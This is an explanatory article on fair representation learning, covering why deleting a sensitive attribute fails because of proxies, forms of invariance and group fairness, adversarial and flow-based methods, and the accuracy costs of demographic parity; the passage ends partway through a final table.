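# Removing a sensitive attribute from a model's representation: accuracy, changing populations and fairness

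## What it means for a representation to ignore a sensitive attribute

Researchers in fair representation learning try to make a machine learning model's decisions fair by changing its intermediate computations. Most modern models first turn an input, such as a loan application or a chest X-ray, into a list of numbers called the representation, then compute a decision from that list alone. If the representation contained no information about a person's sex or race, no decision based on it alone could treat the sexes or races differently as groups. Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) formulated the idea this way in *Learning Fair Representations*, and researchers have debated ever since whether it works, what trade-offs it involves and whether it is the right goal.

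Some notation helps. X is the input and Y is the true outcome, for instance whether a patient is ill (Y = 1) or healthy (Y = 0). A is the sensitive attribute: a group membership such as sex, race or age band that should not unfairly affect a decision. An encoder g turns the input into the representation Z, and a predictor h turns Z into a prediction Ŷ:

X → Z → Ŷ, with Z = g(X) and Ŷ = h(Z)

In an X-ray model, X is the grid of pixels, Z might be a few hundred numbers, and h might be a weighted sum of those numbers with a cut-off. Often h first computes a risk score R between 0 and 1, and a threshold then turns R into a yes or a no. Zhao and Gordon (2019) point out in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that even a linear classifier fits this scheme, because its encoder can pass the input through unchanged.

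Although the prediction Ŷ is what affects people, Zemel and colleagues put the fairness requirement on the representation Z so that different parties could handle fairness and accuracy. An impartial party builds the encoder, and vendors who want to classify people receive only Z. The vendors can then maximize accuracy freely, because they cannot use information that Z does not contain.

### Why deleting the column fails

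Deleting the column for sex does not make a model ignore sex, because of proxies, which are other features that carry information about it. Computer scientists call this approach "fairness through unawareness". The best-known example of a proxy being used to discriminate is redlining, in which lenders refused or limited services to whole neighbourhoods, generally because the residents were poor or were people of color. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, list redlining as one form of discrimination by "redundant encoding", where a test on some other feature replaces a test on group membership.

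A postcode is a single strong proxy, and one could delete it too. Weak proxies are harder to deal with because they can be combined. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the example of visits to pinterest.com, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States. A whole browsing history can reveal much more about a person's gender than one such visit.

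How much is easy to work out. The usual yardstick is the AUC, the chance that a classifier's score s is higher for a random positive case than for a random negative one, with ties counting half:

AUC = Pr(s(positive case) > s(negative case))

Suppose that each feature follows a bell curve in both groups, with averages a tenth of a standard deviation apart. One such feature tells the groups apart with an AUC of about 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A hundred independent features of this kind reach 0.76 together, and a thousand reach 0.99. With that many features, a model trained without the column for sex can learn nearly the same function from the other features.

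A medical image has no column to delete. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from the image alone. Radiologists tend to think this is almost impossible, but the networks reached an AUC between 0.91 and 0.99 on X-rays. The team looked for a proxy that would explain this and did not find one. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave at most 0.65. In most cases, the networks did about as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole.

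The result does not extend to every kind of image. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart. They predicted race much less well, and what success they had seemed to depend on known confounders. How much information about an attribute remains after its column is removed depends on the attribute and the data.

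These networks had race or sex as their training target. A model that someone trained to find disease might never pick the information up, so researchers check with a probe. They freeze the disease model, collect its Z for a set of people, train a separate classifier c to predict A from Z, and measure its AUC on people it has not seen:

probe AUC = Pr(c(Z₁) > c(Z₀)), with Z₁ from a random member of one group and Z₀ from a random member of the other

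Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness*, did this with ordinary models that never received A as an input. On Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, their best probe reached 0.93, and on two chest X-ray tasks it reached 0.98. They had first removed half of the positive cases from one group, so these are not quite the figures for untouched data, but the attribute was plainly there. (A low probe AUC is weaker evidence than a high one, since a better probe might still succeed.)

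A model may retain information about a sensitive attribute after the attribute is deleted, but this does not necessarily make its decisions unfair. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) tested how deletion affects decisions in four public-policy problems and found mixed results. Deletion somewhat reduced disparities in education crowdfunding and student outcome prediction but did not eliminate them, and the student models lost some precision. It changed nothing in housing safety. In a programme for the mental health of inmates, the models without race were somewhat less fair on average. Four problems are a small sample, but they are enough to show that deletion does not reliably make decisions fairer. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey, concludes that deletion is generally insufficient because other features, typically location,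 can still reveal the attribute.

### Two kinds of invariance, three kinds of fairness

If deleting the column for the sensitive attribute A is not enough, A has to be removed from the representation Z itself. Engineers usually attempt this by training the encoder against an adversary that is trained to predict A from Z. They might have either of two goals.

Marginal invariance means that the representation has the same distribution in every group:

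Pr(Z = z | A = 0) = Pr(Z = z | A = 1) for every z

Someone who sees a person's Z then learns nothing about the person's group. Zemel and colleagues made the original proposal, which sorted people into a fixed set of prototypes and required that, for each prototype, a random member of one group be as likely to land on it as a random member of the other.

Class-conditional invariance means that the representation has the same distribution in every group among people with the same true outcome:

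Pr(Z = z | Y = y, A = 0) = Pr(Z = z | Y = y, A = 1) for every z and for y = 0 and 1

Here Z may still say something about a person's group, but no more than it says by way of the outcome.

The gap between the two conditions comes from the base rate, the share of a group whose true outcome is positive (prevalence, when the outcome is a disease):

πₐ = Pr(Y = 1 | A = a)

The distribution of representations in group a is a mixture of the distributions for its positive and negative members, with weights πₐ and 1 − πₐ. Under class-conditional invariance, these two distributions are the same in both groups, so only the weights can differ. Marginal invariance therefore holds if the groups have equal base rates, but generally fails if they don't.

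Both conditions concern Z. The standard definitions of group fairness concern what comes out at the end, and three of them matter here. Demographic parity means that every group receives positive predictions at the same rate:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced, means that every group has the same true positive rate (the share of positive cases that the model catches) and the same false positive rate (the share of negative cases that it wrongly marks as positive):

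Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1) for y = 0 and 1

Calibration by group means that a given risk score stands for the same actual frequency of the outcome in every group:

Pr(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r for every score r and every group a

So of the patients with a score of 0.3, three in ten are ill, whichever group one looks at.

Marginal invariance guarantees demographic parity, and class-conditional invariance guarantees equalized odds. The predictor uses only Z, so if Z has the same distribution in two groups (or among the ill in both groups and among the healthy in both), then so does anything computed from Z. This holds for every predictor and every threshold, provided that the threshold is the same for both groups. Invariance is stricter than the fairness criterion it guarantees because, as Parikh and colleagues note, a model can reach equal rates at one threshold while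 its representations still differ by group.

Calibration by group has no such counterpart. Unconstrained training, which optimizes for accuracy with no fairness term, tends to produce it. The best possible score, Pr(Y = 1 | X), is calibrated for any group identifiable from X. *Classification* reports a check on US census data in which an off-the-shelf model came close to calibration for both sexes and for the three largest racial groups.

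### Two groups of 1,000 patients

A small invented example shows how these definitions differ. Two groups have 1,000 patients each. In group 1, 300 are ill, and in group 2, 100 are ill, so the base rates are 30% and 10%. The representation Z is a single digit, 0 or 1, and the clinic flags everyone whose digit is 1, so Z is the same as the prediction Ŷ.

Code M flags 200 people in each group. In group 1, it flags 200 of the 300 ill people. In group 2, it flags all 100 ill people and 100 healthy people. Code C flags 80% of the ill people and 10% of the healthy people in each group.

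| | Code M, group 1 | Code M, group 2 | Code C, group 1 | Code C, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill people flagged | 200 of 300 | 100 of 100 | 240 of 300 | 80 of 100 |
| Healthy people flagged | 0 of 700 | 100 of 900 | 70 of 700 | 90 of 900 |
| Share of the group flagged | 20% | 20% | 31% | 17% |
| True positive rate | 67% | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 11% | 10% | 10% |
| Share of flagged people who are ill | 100% | 50% | 77% | 47% |

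The digit in code M is 1 for exactly a fifth of each group, so the code has marginal invariance and therefore demographic parity. A probe on it would score 0.5. But code M has neither class-conditional invariance nor equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues objected to this pattern, noting that demographic parity lets a lender accept qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each group.

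Code C satisfies class-conditional invariance and equalized odds but not marginal invariance or demographic parity. A probe on the whole population would score 0.57, because a flag is more common in group 1. It would score 0.5 on the ill alone or the healthy alone.

Neither code allows calibration by group. Under code M, a flagged patient is certainly ill in group 1 but has an even chance of being ill in group 2, so no single risk score is right for both. Under code C, 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy patients are flagged in each group, so a flag multiplies the odds of illness by eight. But the odds before the flag are 3 to 7 in group 1 and 1 to 9 in group 2, so a flagged patient has a 77% chance of being ill in group 1 and a 47% chance in group 2.

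A perfect code, which nobody has, would flag the 400 ill people and no one else. It would satisfy equalized odds and calibration by group but fail demographic parity, because it would flag 30% of one group and 10% of the other. Zhao and Gordon later quantified the accuracy that demographic parity rules out in such cases.

### How one population can differ from another

All of these definitions describe a model together with a population. Distribution shift is any difference between the population P where engineers build a model and the population Q where they use it. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) distinguish several mechanisms of shift in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*. To separate these mechanisms, it helps to split the outcome into D, the patient's real condition, and Y, the label in the records, which may be wrong.

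- A change in who appears: P(A) ≠ Q(A). A model from a hospital that mostly sees group 1 moves to one that mostly sees group 2. Every definition above looks inside the groups, so a change in their sizes and nothing else leaves them all standing, though overall accuracy may move.
- A change in base rates by group: P(D | A) ≠ Q(D | A). New diagnostic criteria may fit one group better than the old ones did, or a new contraceptive may alter the risks of women and not of men. Engineers also produce this shift themselves when they resample a dataset.
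- A change in how the outcome shows itself in each group: P(X | D, A) ≠ Q(X | D, A). If doctors in one place diagnose women later than men, the same disease looks more advanced on women's X-rays there.
- A change in how people assign labels: P(Y | D, A) ≠ Q(Y | D, A). Two hospitals may follow different rules for recording a diagnosis, and one of them may apply its rule unevenly.

Jones and colleagues describe the last three mainly as differences between groups inside one dataset. These differences become shifts when they are absent, or differ in size, in the population where the model is used. A difference between groups is not necessarily a bias. Disease rates can differ for physiological reasons or because one group had worse access to a doctor, and only someone who knows the field can tell which.

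### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement arises because researchers want invariance for different reasons, so they can disagree about whether the same method succeeds. Some want equal rates between groups and will give up accuracy to get them. Others want the best achievable performance for each group on data like the training data. A third group regards the training data as biased and wants a model that does well once the bias is gone.

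The disagreement in the example is about the recorded counts of 300 and 100 ill people. If those counts are accurate, should Z be allowed to reflect the difference? Does the answer change if half of the illness in group 2 was never recorded? And if the base rates are different among next year's patients, which of the guarantees is still worth having?

Researchers also disagree about whether group information in Z is harmful merely by being present. Gichoya and colleagues wrote that the ability to predict race is not itself the important issue, but in the next sentence called it an enormous risk. Parikh and colleagues argue that Z must contain some group information whenever groups differ in the outcome, and that engineers should aim for the smallest amount that still allows accurate, robust and fair prediction, rather than for none. All sides first need to know whether anyone can recover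 the attribute from Z.

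## The case for removing the attribute

Zemel and colleagues wanted to enforce fairness once, in the representation, rather than separately in each classifier. They called a representation "sanitized" if it hid whether a person belonged to the protected group and kept as much other information as possible. Anyone could then run any unmodified classification algorithm on the sanitized data and get a fair classifier. A regulator would not need to inspect each vendor's model or trust the vendor's intentions.

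*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) describes two kinds of vendor to guard against. An indifferent vendor cares only about accuracy, while an adversarial vendor wants to discriminate. A safeguard against the adversarial vendor also covers the indifferent one, because a vendor who isn't trying to treat the groups differently can't do so more than the most effective adversarial vendor could.

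### Why the guarantee covers every user

Marginal invariance gives demographic parity for any predictor h that a vendor builds on Z. This is a case of the data-processing inequality from information theory:

I(h(Z); A) ≤ I(Z; A)

Here I is mutual information, which is zero when two quantities are independent. Computing something from Z can lose information about A but cannot add any. The argument assumes that the vendor has only Z. A vendor who also has the customer's photograph has a second source of information about A.

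Training never achieves exact invariance, so supporters need a version for representations that are nearly invariant. It uses the statistical distance between the two groups' representations, which is the largest gap that any yes-or-no test μ can produce:

Δ = max over μ of | Pr(μ(Z) = 1 | A = 0) − Pr(μ(Z) = 1 | A = 1) |

A vendor's predictor is such a test, so its parity gap, the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions, is at most Δ. The value of Δ also limits how accurately anyone can guess the group from Z. With both groups weighted equally, the best possible guesser is right with probability (1 + Δ)/2. In the clinic example, code C flagged 31% of one group and 17% of the other, so Δ is 0.14 and the best guesser is right 57% of the time.

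Madras and colleagues proved the link by using a model's decisions to guess the sensitive attribute. Suppose a lender's model approves group 0 more often than group 1. Someone who guesses "group 1" whenever the model rejects an applicant, and "group 0" otherwise, does better than chance by an amount that depends only on the parity gap. The best guesser with access to the representation does at least as well. So an engineer who alters the representation until even the best guesser does little better than chance also limits the parity gap of every lender's model that uses it.

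### Prototypes

Zemel and colleagues represented each person by a list of probabilities, one for each of a fixed set of prototypes, and minimized a weighted sum of three losses:

L = w₁·L_parity + w₂·L_reconstruction + w₃·L_prediction

L_parity takes the average probability of each prototype in each group and adds up the differences between the groups. L_reconstruction measures how badly the prototypes reproduce X, and L_prediction measures how badly they predict Y.

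On the Adult census data, the largest difference on any prototype was 0.0027. The team also tested the representation on a new task by training it to predict income while hiding gender, then fitting a linear model to predict age from it. Compared with a linear model on the raw data, accuracy fell by less than 7% and the parity gap fell by more than 97%.

However, L_parity compares only averages, and the proof that it leads to equal treatment holds only for predictors that are linear in the probabilities. Suppose that half of group 0 has probability 1 for some prototype and the other half has probability 0, while everyone in group 1 has probability 0.5. The averages match, but a vendor who approves only people above 0.9 approves half of group 0 and nobody in group 1. *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (Louizos, Swersky and colleagues, 2015) described this kind of leak, and on Adult a random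 forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) recovered the attribute from the prototype representation. Later methods compare the groups' whole distributions.

### Training against an adversary

Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, trained four neural networks together. The encoder computes Z from X, the decoder reconstructs X from Z, the predictor computes Y from Z, and the adversary c computes a probability that A = 1 from Z. Their joint loss is

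L = α·C + β·D + γ·E

C is the reconstruction error and E is the predictor's error. D measures how well the adversary does:

D = average of [ A·log c(Z) + (1 − A)·log(1 − c(Z)) ]

D is always negative and gets closer to 0 as the adversary improves. Training alternates between two steps, each on a small random batch of people:

1. Keep the other networks fixed and adjust the adversary to raise L. Only D depends on the adversary, so it gets better at predicting A.
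2. Keep the adversary fixed and adjust the other three networks to lower L. This moves the encoder towards a Z from which the current adversary predicts A badly. C and E stop the encoder from simply giving everyone the same Z.

The balance is delicate because the encoder gets only a weak signal about how to change if the adversary is too good, and an uninformative one if it is too poor. Edwards and Storkey called the procedure a heuristic and gave no guarantee that it converges. They tried 100 random settings each of the adversarial and prototype methods on Adult and on a dataset of hospital readmissions. The adversarial method gave a better balance of accuracy and parity over most of the range.

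Madras and colleagues kept the four networks and changed the adversary's score. D averages over people, so a large group outweighs a small one, whereas the parity gap gives both groups equal weight. They used

L_adv = 1 − (average error of c in group 0) − (average error of c in group 1)

The highest score any adversary can reach is exactly Δ. A variant gives the adversary Y as well as Z and averages the adversary's error separately for each combination of group and outcome. The best score is then an upper bound on the sum of the groups' differences in false positive and false negative rates, so an engineer can use the same setup to train for class-conditional invariance.

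The theorem concerns the best possible adversary, but training may produce a weaker one, whose score would underestimate Δ. Adversarial training therefore encourages invariance but does not guarantee it, and other researchers have since used stronger probes to recover the attribute from such representations.

### Matching the distributions directly

Louizos and colleagues used no adversary. Their encoder receives X and A, and their decoder reconstructs X from Z and A. Since the decoder gets A separately, Z does not have to carry it. The model also pulls everyone's Z towards the same fixed bell-shaped distribution, regardless of group.

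This was not enough when outcome and group were correlated. If the model ignores Y during training, stripping out A may strip out Y too, and leave a Z that is useless for prediction. If the model is trained to keep Y in Z, information about A can come in with it. So they added a penalty, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how similar people's representations are within and between groups:

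MMD = (average k within group 0) + (average k within group 1) − 2·(average k between groups)

The similarity k(z, z′) = exp(−γ‖z − z′‖²) is 1 for identical representations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If people resemble the other group as much as their own, the terms cancel. Training maximizes

F = F_autoencoder − β·MMD

where F_autoencoder rewards good reconstruction, good prediction of Y and closeness to the fixed distribution.

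With unlimited data, an MMD of zero would mean that the two distributions are identical, so marginal invariance would be exact. The team estimated this MMD from batches of 100 people, using a faster approximation, and reduced it without reaching zero. A small MMD does not imply a small Δ. Madras and colleagues measured MMD for several models on health insurance data. One model's MMD was about 300 times smaller than that of a model with no fairness term, yet a probe recovered the patients' age band from both with the same accuracy, 0.787.

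### Encoders that run backwards

In *Fair Normalizing Flows*, Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021) wanted a limit that holds for every adversary, including ones nobody has trained. The best adversary guesses, for each z, the group in which that z is more likely. Working out how well it does requires the probability density of Z in each group, which is intractable with ordinary encoders because many inputs can lead to the same z.

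Their solution was to use a normalizing flow, a neural network whose every step is reversible, with a separate flow f₀ or f₁ for each group. Each z then comes from exactly one input per group, and its density follows from the density pₐ of the inputs:

log p(z | A = a) = log pₐ(fₐ⁻¹(z)) + log | det ∂fₐ⁻¹(z)/∂z |

The last term corrects for how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space around z. Since Δ itself has no usable gradient, training minimizes a substitute:

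L = γ·(KL₀₁ + KL₁₀) + (1 − γ)·L_prediction

KL₀₁ and KL₁₀ are the Kullback–Leibler divergences, in each direction, between the groups' representations. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Δ² is at most a quarter of the sum of the two. After training, the team estimated Δ from samples, with a known margin of error. The accuracy of any adversary is at most (1 + Δ)/2.

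A toy problem shows why separate encoders help. Group 0 forms two clouds of points above the horizontal axis, and group 1 forms two clouds below it. The positive cases are in the right-hand cloud for group 0 and the left-hand cloud for group 1. If one encoder leaves group 0 unchanged and the other rotates group 1 by half a turn, the clouds coincide and every positive case is on the right. This removes the group from the representation but keeps the outcome readable. Across 100 random starts, adversarial training rarely found a representation this good, while the flows did so reliably. However, choosing the encoder requires knowing each person's group.

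On Adult, the proven limit on any adversary's accuracy at recovering gender was 61.1%. A network trained as a check reached 59.6%, and accuracy on the income task was 84.4%. The method of Madras and colleagues had slightly higher income accuracy, 86.1%, but a larger network than the one used in training recovered gender 84.6% of the time. The 61.1% limit corresponds to a Δ of 0.22, so a vendor's predictor could still have a parity gap of up to 22 percentage points, though the gap of a particular predictor can be much smaller. For one classifier on health data, the flows cut the parity gap from 0.39 to 0.08 while accuracy fell by 3.9%.

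The proof also holds only for the input densities that the team estimated. If each estimate is within ε/2 of the true density, the true Δ is at most ε larger than the estimated one, but Balunović and colleagues say that ε is often impossible to compute. They worked only with tables and removed uninformative columns to make estimation easier. They warn that the effects of poor estimates are largely unexplored for data with many dimensions.

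### One representation, ten new tasks

Madras and colleagues ran the first thorough test of whether a representation could be reused in 2018. They used insurance records of more than 60,000 patients and treated being over 70 as the sensitive attribute. They trained the encoder against an adversary that received the label for one task, whether a patient's Charlson index (an estimate of the risk of dying in the next few years) was above zero. They then froze the encoder and trained ordinary networks on its output, with no fairness term, for ten new tasks. Each task predicted whether a patient had claimed for a particular group of conditions that year.

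Their score adds the difference between the groups' false positive rates to the difference between their false negative rates, so the worst possible score is 2. Their representation scored lower than all four alternatives on seven of the ten tasks. Compared with a network trained directly on the raw data, it reduced the score from 0.419 to 0.199 on one task but only from 0.510 to 0.439 on another. They report an average reduction of about 20%, but their figures for the individual tasks give about 40%. Accuracy fell only marginally more than with the other reused representations.

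The results of two of the alternatives support modifying the representation Z rather than the predictions. One penalized unfair predictions on the original task, and the other used an adversary that received only the predictions and the true outcomes. Neither made predictions on the new tasks much fairer. Even when a predictor is fair on one task, Z can still contain all the information a vendor needs to make unfair predictions on another.

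The representation still contained some information about age, though. A probe predicted the age band with an accuracy of 0.761, compared with 0.787 for a representation trained without a fairness term and about 0.74 for always guessing the larger group. No theorem covered this result, because the adversary was given the outcome of the original task, and equal error rates on that outcome imply nothing about error rates on another. Demographic parity does carry over to other tasks in theory, because its definition does not involve the outcome Y.

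### A model that hides whichever column the user names

Adversarial training is still in use. Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues applied it to tabular foundation models in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (August 2026). These networks are trained once on a huge variety of tables. A user then supplies some labelled rows, and the model predicts the labels of new rows without further training.

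Their model, FairTFM, was trained on 300,000 synthetic tables. For each table, the training program picked a random column to serve as the sensitive attribute. One output of the network predicts the label and another predicts the attribute, with the loss

L = (error on the label) + λ·(error on the attribute)

A gradient reversal layer between the second output and the rest of the network flips the sign of the training signal. As a result, the output layer gets better at predicting the attribute while the shared representation becomes less useful for predicting it. Both updates happen in one pass, whereas earlier methods alternated between two steps. To hide gender, a bank marks the gender column in its labelled rows. The new rows do not need to contain that column.

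To test the representation, the team trained probes on income data from Alabama and averaged the results over gender, race and age. The average AUC for the attribute was 0.783 on the raw columns, 0.746 on the representation of a comparable model with no fairness term, and 0.542 on FairTFM with λ = 25. The AUC for any one attribute may be higher than the average. The team calls the probes linear but also says it used XGBoost, which combines decision trees and is not linear. They also report that the AUC for the label fell only from 0.834 to 0.805, but at λ = 0.7, a much weaker setting.

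The drawback of λ = 25 is easier to see in the paper's main test, which averages results over 120 tasks built from US census surveys. The table compares FairTFM with TabPFN-2.5, a leading model with no fairness term. Here the equalized odds gap is the difference between groups in true positive rate or in false positive rate, whichever is larger.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC for the label | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
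|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.5 | 0.770 | 0.801 | 0.121 | 0.145 |
| FairTFM, λ = 0.7 | 0.729 | 0.754 | 0.077 | 0.098 |
| FairTFM, λ = 10 | 0.711 | 0.743 | 0.063 | 0.076 |
| FairTFM, λ = 25 | 0.688 | 0.731 | 0.059 | 0.072 |

Some of the difference in accuracy comes from FairTFM's size, because Kenfack and colleagues deliberately built it on a small network. On ten of the tasks, they compared it with the same network trained without the fairness parts. With λ = 0.7 the two ended with very similar accuracy, but with λ = 25 FairTFM remained clearly less accurate. Most of the gain in parity comes at lower values of λ. Raising λ from 10 to 25 lowers accuracy by 2.3 points and narrows the parity gap by only 0.4 points.

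### Where the case is strongest

Removal makes most sense when the designer cannot trust the user. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, distinguish malicious users, users who care only about accuracy, and users who want to be fair. Users who want to be fair can constrain their own predictions and keep all the information in the data. To protect against a malicious user, the designer must ensure that every classifier that can be built on Z is fair. Marginal invariance ensures this for demographic parity. Lechner and colleagues accept that this is achievable if the designer knows the population and it stays fixed, but they prove that the guarantee fails when the population shifts. FairTFM is a weaker safeguard against malicious users because it relies on the user to mark the right column.

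The case is also strong when nobody knows what the later tasks will be. A designer cannot equalize error rates on an outcome that is not yet defined, but can equalize the distribution of Z. The designer usually still has to choose the sensitive attribute in advance. In his lecture slides *Algorithmic Fairness*, Creager points out this limitation of the method he developed with Madras.

Finally, the groups should have equal base rates. A perfect predictor then satisfies demographic parity, so an encoder can discard A and keep everything about Y, as in the toy problem with the clouds. When base rates differ, any Z that reveals the outcome also reveals something about the group. Zemel and colleagues conceded this in 2013, giving the example of a population whose members are more likely to succeed at university. They described finding a framework that does not force equality or quotas as an important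 open problem. Balunović and colleagues encountered the same difficulty on a crime dataset in which label and attribute were highly correlated. Reducing Δ from 1.00 to 0.23 lowered accuracy from 85% to 69%.

Unknown tasks and equal base rates are hard to have together, because a designer who does not know the tasks cannot check their base rates. In the insurance data, the groups were patients above and below 70, and few illnesses are equally common in both.

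## The case that removal costs accuracy when groups differ

Zhao and Gordon derived a lower bound on the error of a predictor that satisfies demographic parity when the groups' base rates differ. The bound holds for every encoder and predictor, regardless of the training method.

### The bound

Write errₐ for the error rate in group a:

errₐ = Pr(Ŷ ≠ Y | A = a)

If a predictor satisfies demographic parity, then

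err₀ + err₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|

The two error rates add up to at least the gap in base rates. The proof takes three steps.

1. Let fₐ be the share of group a that receives a positive prediction. With no errors, fₐ would equal the base rate πₐ. Each wrong "yes" raises the number of positive predictions by one and each wrong "no" lowers it by one, so fₐ can't be further from πₐ than the error rate: |fₐ − πₐ| ≤ errₐ.
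2. Under demographic parity, f₀ and f₁ are the same number, f.
3. The distance from π₀ to π₁ is never more than the distance from π₀ to f plus the distance from f to π₁ (the triangle inequality). So |π₀ − π₁| ≤ |π₀ − f| + |f − π₁| ≤ err₀ + err₁.

Code M from the clinic example meets the bound exactly. It misses 100 ill people among the 1,000 in group 1 and wrongly flags 100 healthy people among the 1,000 in group 2. The error rate is therefore 10% in each group, and the two rates add up to the 20-point gap between the base rates of 30% and 10%. No code with demographic parity could have a lower sum.

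The bound counts both groups equally, whatever their sizes, so the errors it requires can all fall on a small group. Suppose group 2 made up only 5% of the clinic's patients. The way to reach parity with the fewest errors would be to diagnose group 1 perfectly and flag 30% of group 2 as well, which means wrongly flagging a fifth of group 2. The overall error rate would be just 1%, and an engineer who looked only at overall accuracy might not notice.

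When invariance is only approximate, f₀ and f₁ differ, and the path from π₀ to π₁ has an extra stretch of length |f₀ − f₁|. This is the parity gap, which never exceeds the statistical distance Δ, so

err₀ + err₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁| − |f₀ − f₁| ≥ |π₀ − π₁| − Δ

The bound therefore weakens quickly as invariance loosens. On the Adult census data, the base rates differ by 0.197 and Balunović and colleagues guaranteed a Δ of 0.22, so the bound rules out nothing.

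### What happened on census data

Zhao and Gordon ran an experiment on the Adult dataset, where 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women earned at least $50,000 a year. They trained a network with three hidden layers to predict income, then trained the same network against an adversary that predicted gender from the last hidden layer. The table gives their results for different weights on the adversary's loss. The last column, the lower bound on the summed error, is the difference between the two income rates (0.197) minus the parity gap.

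| Weight on adversary | Overall error | Sum of the groups' error rates | Parity gap | Lower bound on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.189 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.190 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.032 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.028 | 0.169 |

At the adversary's strongest weight, the parity gap had fallen from 0.189 to 0.028, and overall error had risen from 0.157 to 0.201. This is consistent with Zhao and Gordon's theory, as they say, but the theory does not predict the rise in error. Without any adversary, the two groups' error rates already added up to 0.275, well above the minimum of 0.197 that exact parity requires. The theorem therefore does not rule out a network reaching parity with no additional error.

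The rows for weights 5 and 50 suggest that base rates alone don't explain the lost accuracy. Weight 5 removed most of the parity gap and added only 0.9 percentage points of overall error. Going from 5 to 50 added another 3.5 points of error and narrowed the parity gap by only 0.4 points. In that step, the lower bound rose by 0.004 while the summed error rose by 0.065, so the bound accounts for almost none of the increase. The strong adversary probably made the encoder discard information about income that it could have kept. The sums and differences of the error rates imply that the error rate for women rose from about 8.0% to 12.4%, which is higher than the 11.3% error rate from predicting a low income for every woman.

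The same paper contains a theorem more favourable to removal. If outcomes contain little noise and the best decision rule is nearly the same for both groups, an invariant representation brings the groups' error rates close together. On Adult, the difference between men's and women's error rates barely fell, from 0.115 to 0.112.

### The price when outcomes are uncertain

The bound compares a fair predictor with a perfect one. In practice, people with identical records often have different outcomes, so even the best predictor makes mistakes. The accuracy lost to parity is the error it adds to those mistakes. This loss can't be negative when a model is tested on the population it was trained for, because any predictor that uses Z is also a predictor that uses X.

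Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022), in *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, calculated the price exactly. Let p be a person's true chance of a positive outcome, given everything in X and A. With no fairness requirement, the best predictor answers "yes" whenever p is above 0.5. Under parity it has to pick one share q for both groups, and it does best by answering "yes" to the q of each group with the highest p. Changing the answer for someone with p = 0.45 adds only 0.1 expected errors, while changing it for someone with p = 0.05 adds 0.9. The minimum error under parity is

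min over q of [ w₀·W(r₀, q) + w₁·W(r₁, q) ]

Here wₐ is group a's share of the population and rₐ is the distribution of p within the group. W(rₐ, q) is the average distance that the values of p must move for a share q to end up at 1 and the rest at 0. In the noise-free setting of Zhao and Gordon, every p is already 0 or 1, so W(rₐ, q) becomes |πₐ − q|.

When outcomes are noisy, base rates alone no longer determine how much requiring parity reduces accuracy. Suppose that everyone in one group has a 40% chance of a positive outcome and everyone in the other has a 10% chance. The most accurate predictor predicts "no" for everybody, so it already satisfies parity, and requiring parity does not reduce accuracy even though the base rates are 30 percentage points apart.

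Conversely, equalizing the rates of "yes" predictions can reduce accuracy even when base rates are equal. Suppose that both groups have a base rate of 40%, but in the first group everyone has p = 0.4, while in the second 40% of people have p = 1 and the rest have p = 0. The best model predicts "yes" for nobody in the first group and for 40% of the second. If the groups are equally large, the most accurate way to equalize these rates is to predict "yes" for a random 40% of the first group, which raises its error rate from 40% to 48%. Xian and colleagues note both possibilities. The loss of accuracy depends on how predictable the outcomes are in each group, as well as how common they are.

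Their calculation assumes a predictor that knows each person's group and may use randomness. An encoder with the same abilities could output the fair prediction as Z, so the minimum accuracy loss is the same under marginal invariance for a single task. Any further loss in an adversarially trained model comes from the training method rather than the fairness requirement. Most experiments report only the total loss, which combines the two.

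### Limits measured in bits

An error rate describes one yes-or-no decision. Information theory can describe everything that Z tells a user about Y. The basic quantity is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

H(Y) = −Σ Pr(Y = y)·log₂ Pr(Y = y)

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. H(Y | Z) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once Z is known. The mutual information I(Z; Y) is how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about Y on average, H(Y) − H(Y | Z).

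Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, assume that X determines both Y and A. They prove that a representation with marginal invariance can then keep at most this much information about the outcome:

max I(Z; Y) = H(Y) − |π₀ − π₁|·H(A)

In the clinic, H(Y) is 0.72 bits, the groups are equally large so that H(A) is 1 bit, and the gap in base rates is 0.2. At most 0.52 bits can survive. A code with three digits reaches this limit:

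| Digit | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 healthy people | 700 healthy people |
| 1 | 200 ill people | 200 healthy people |
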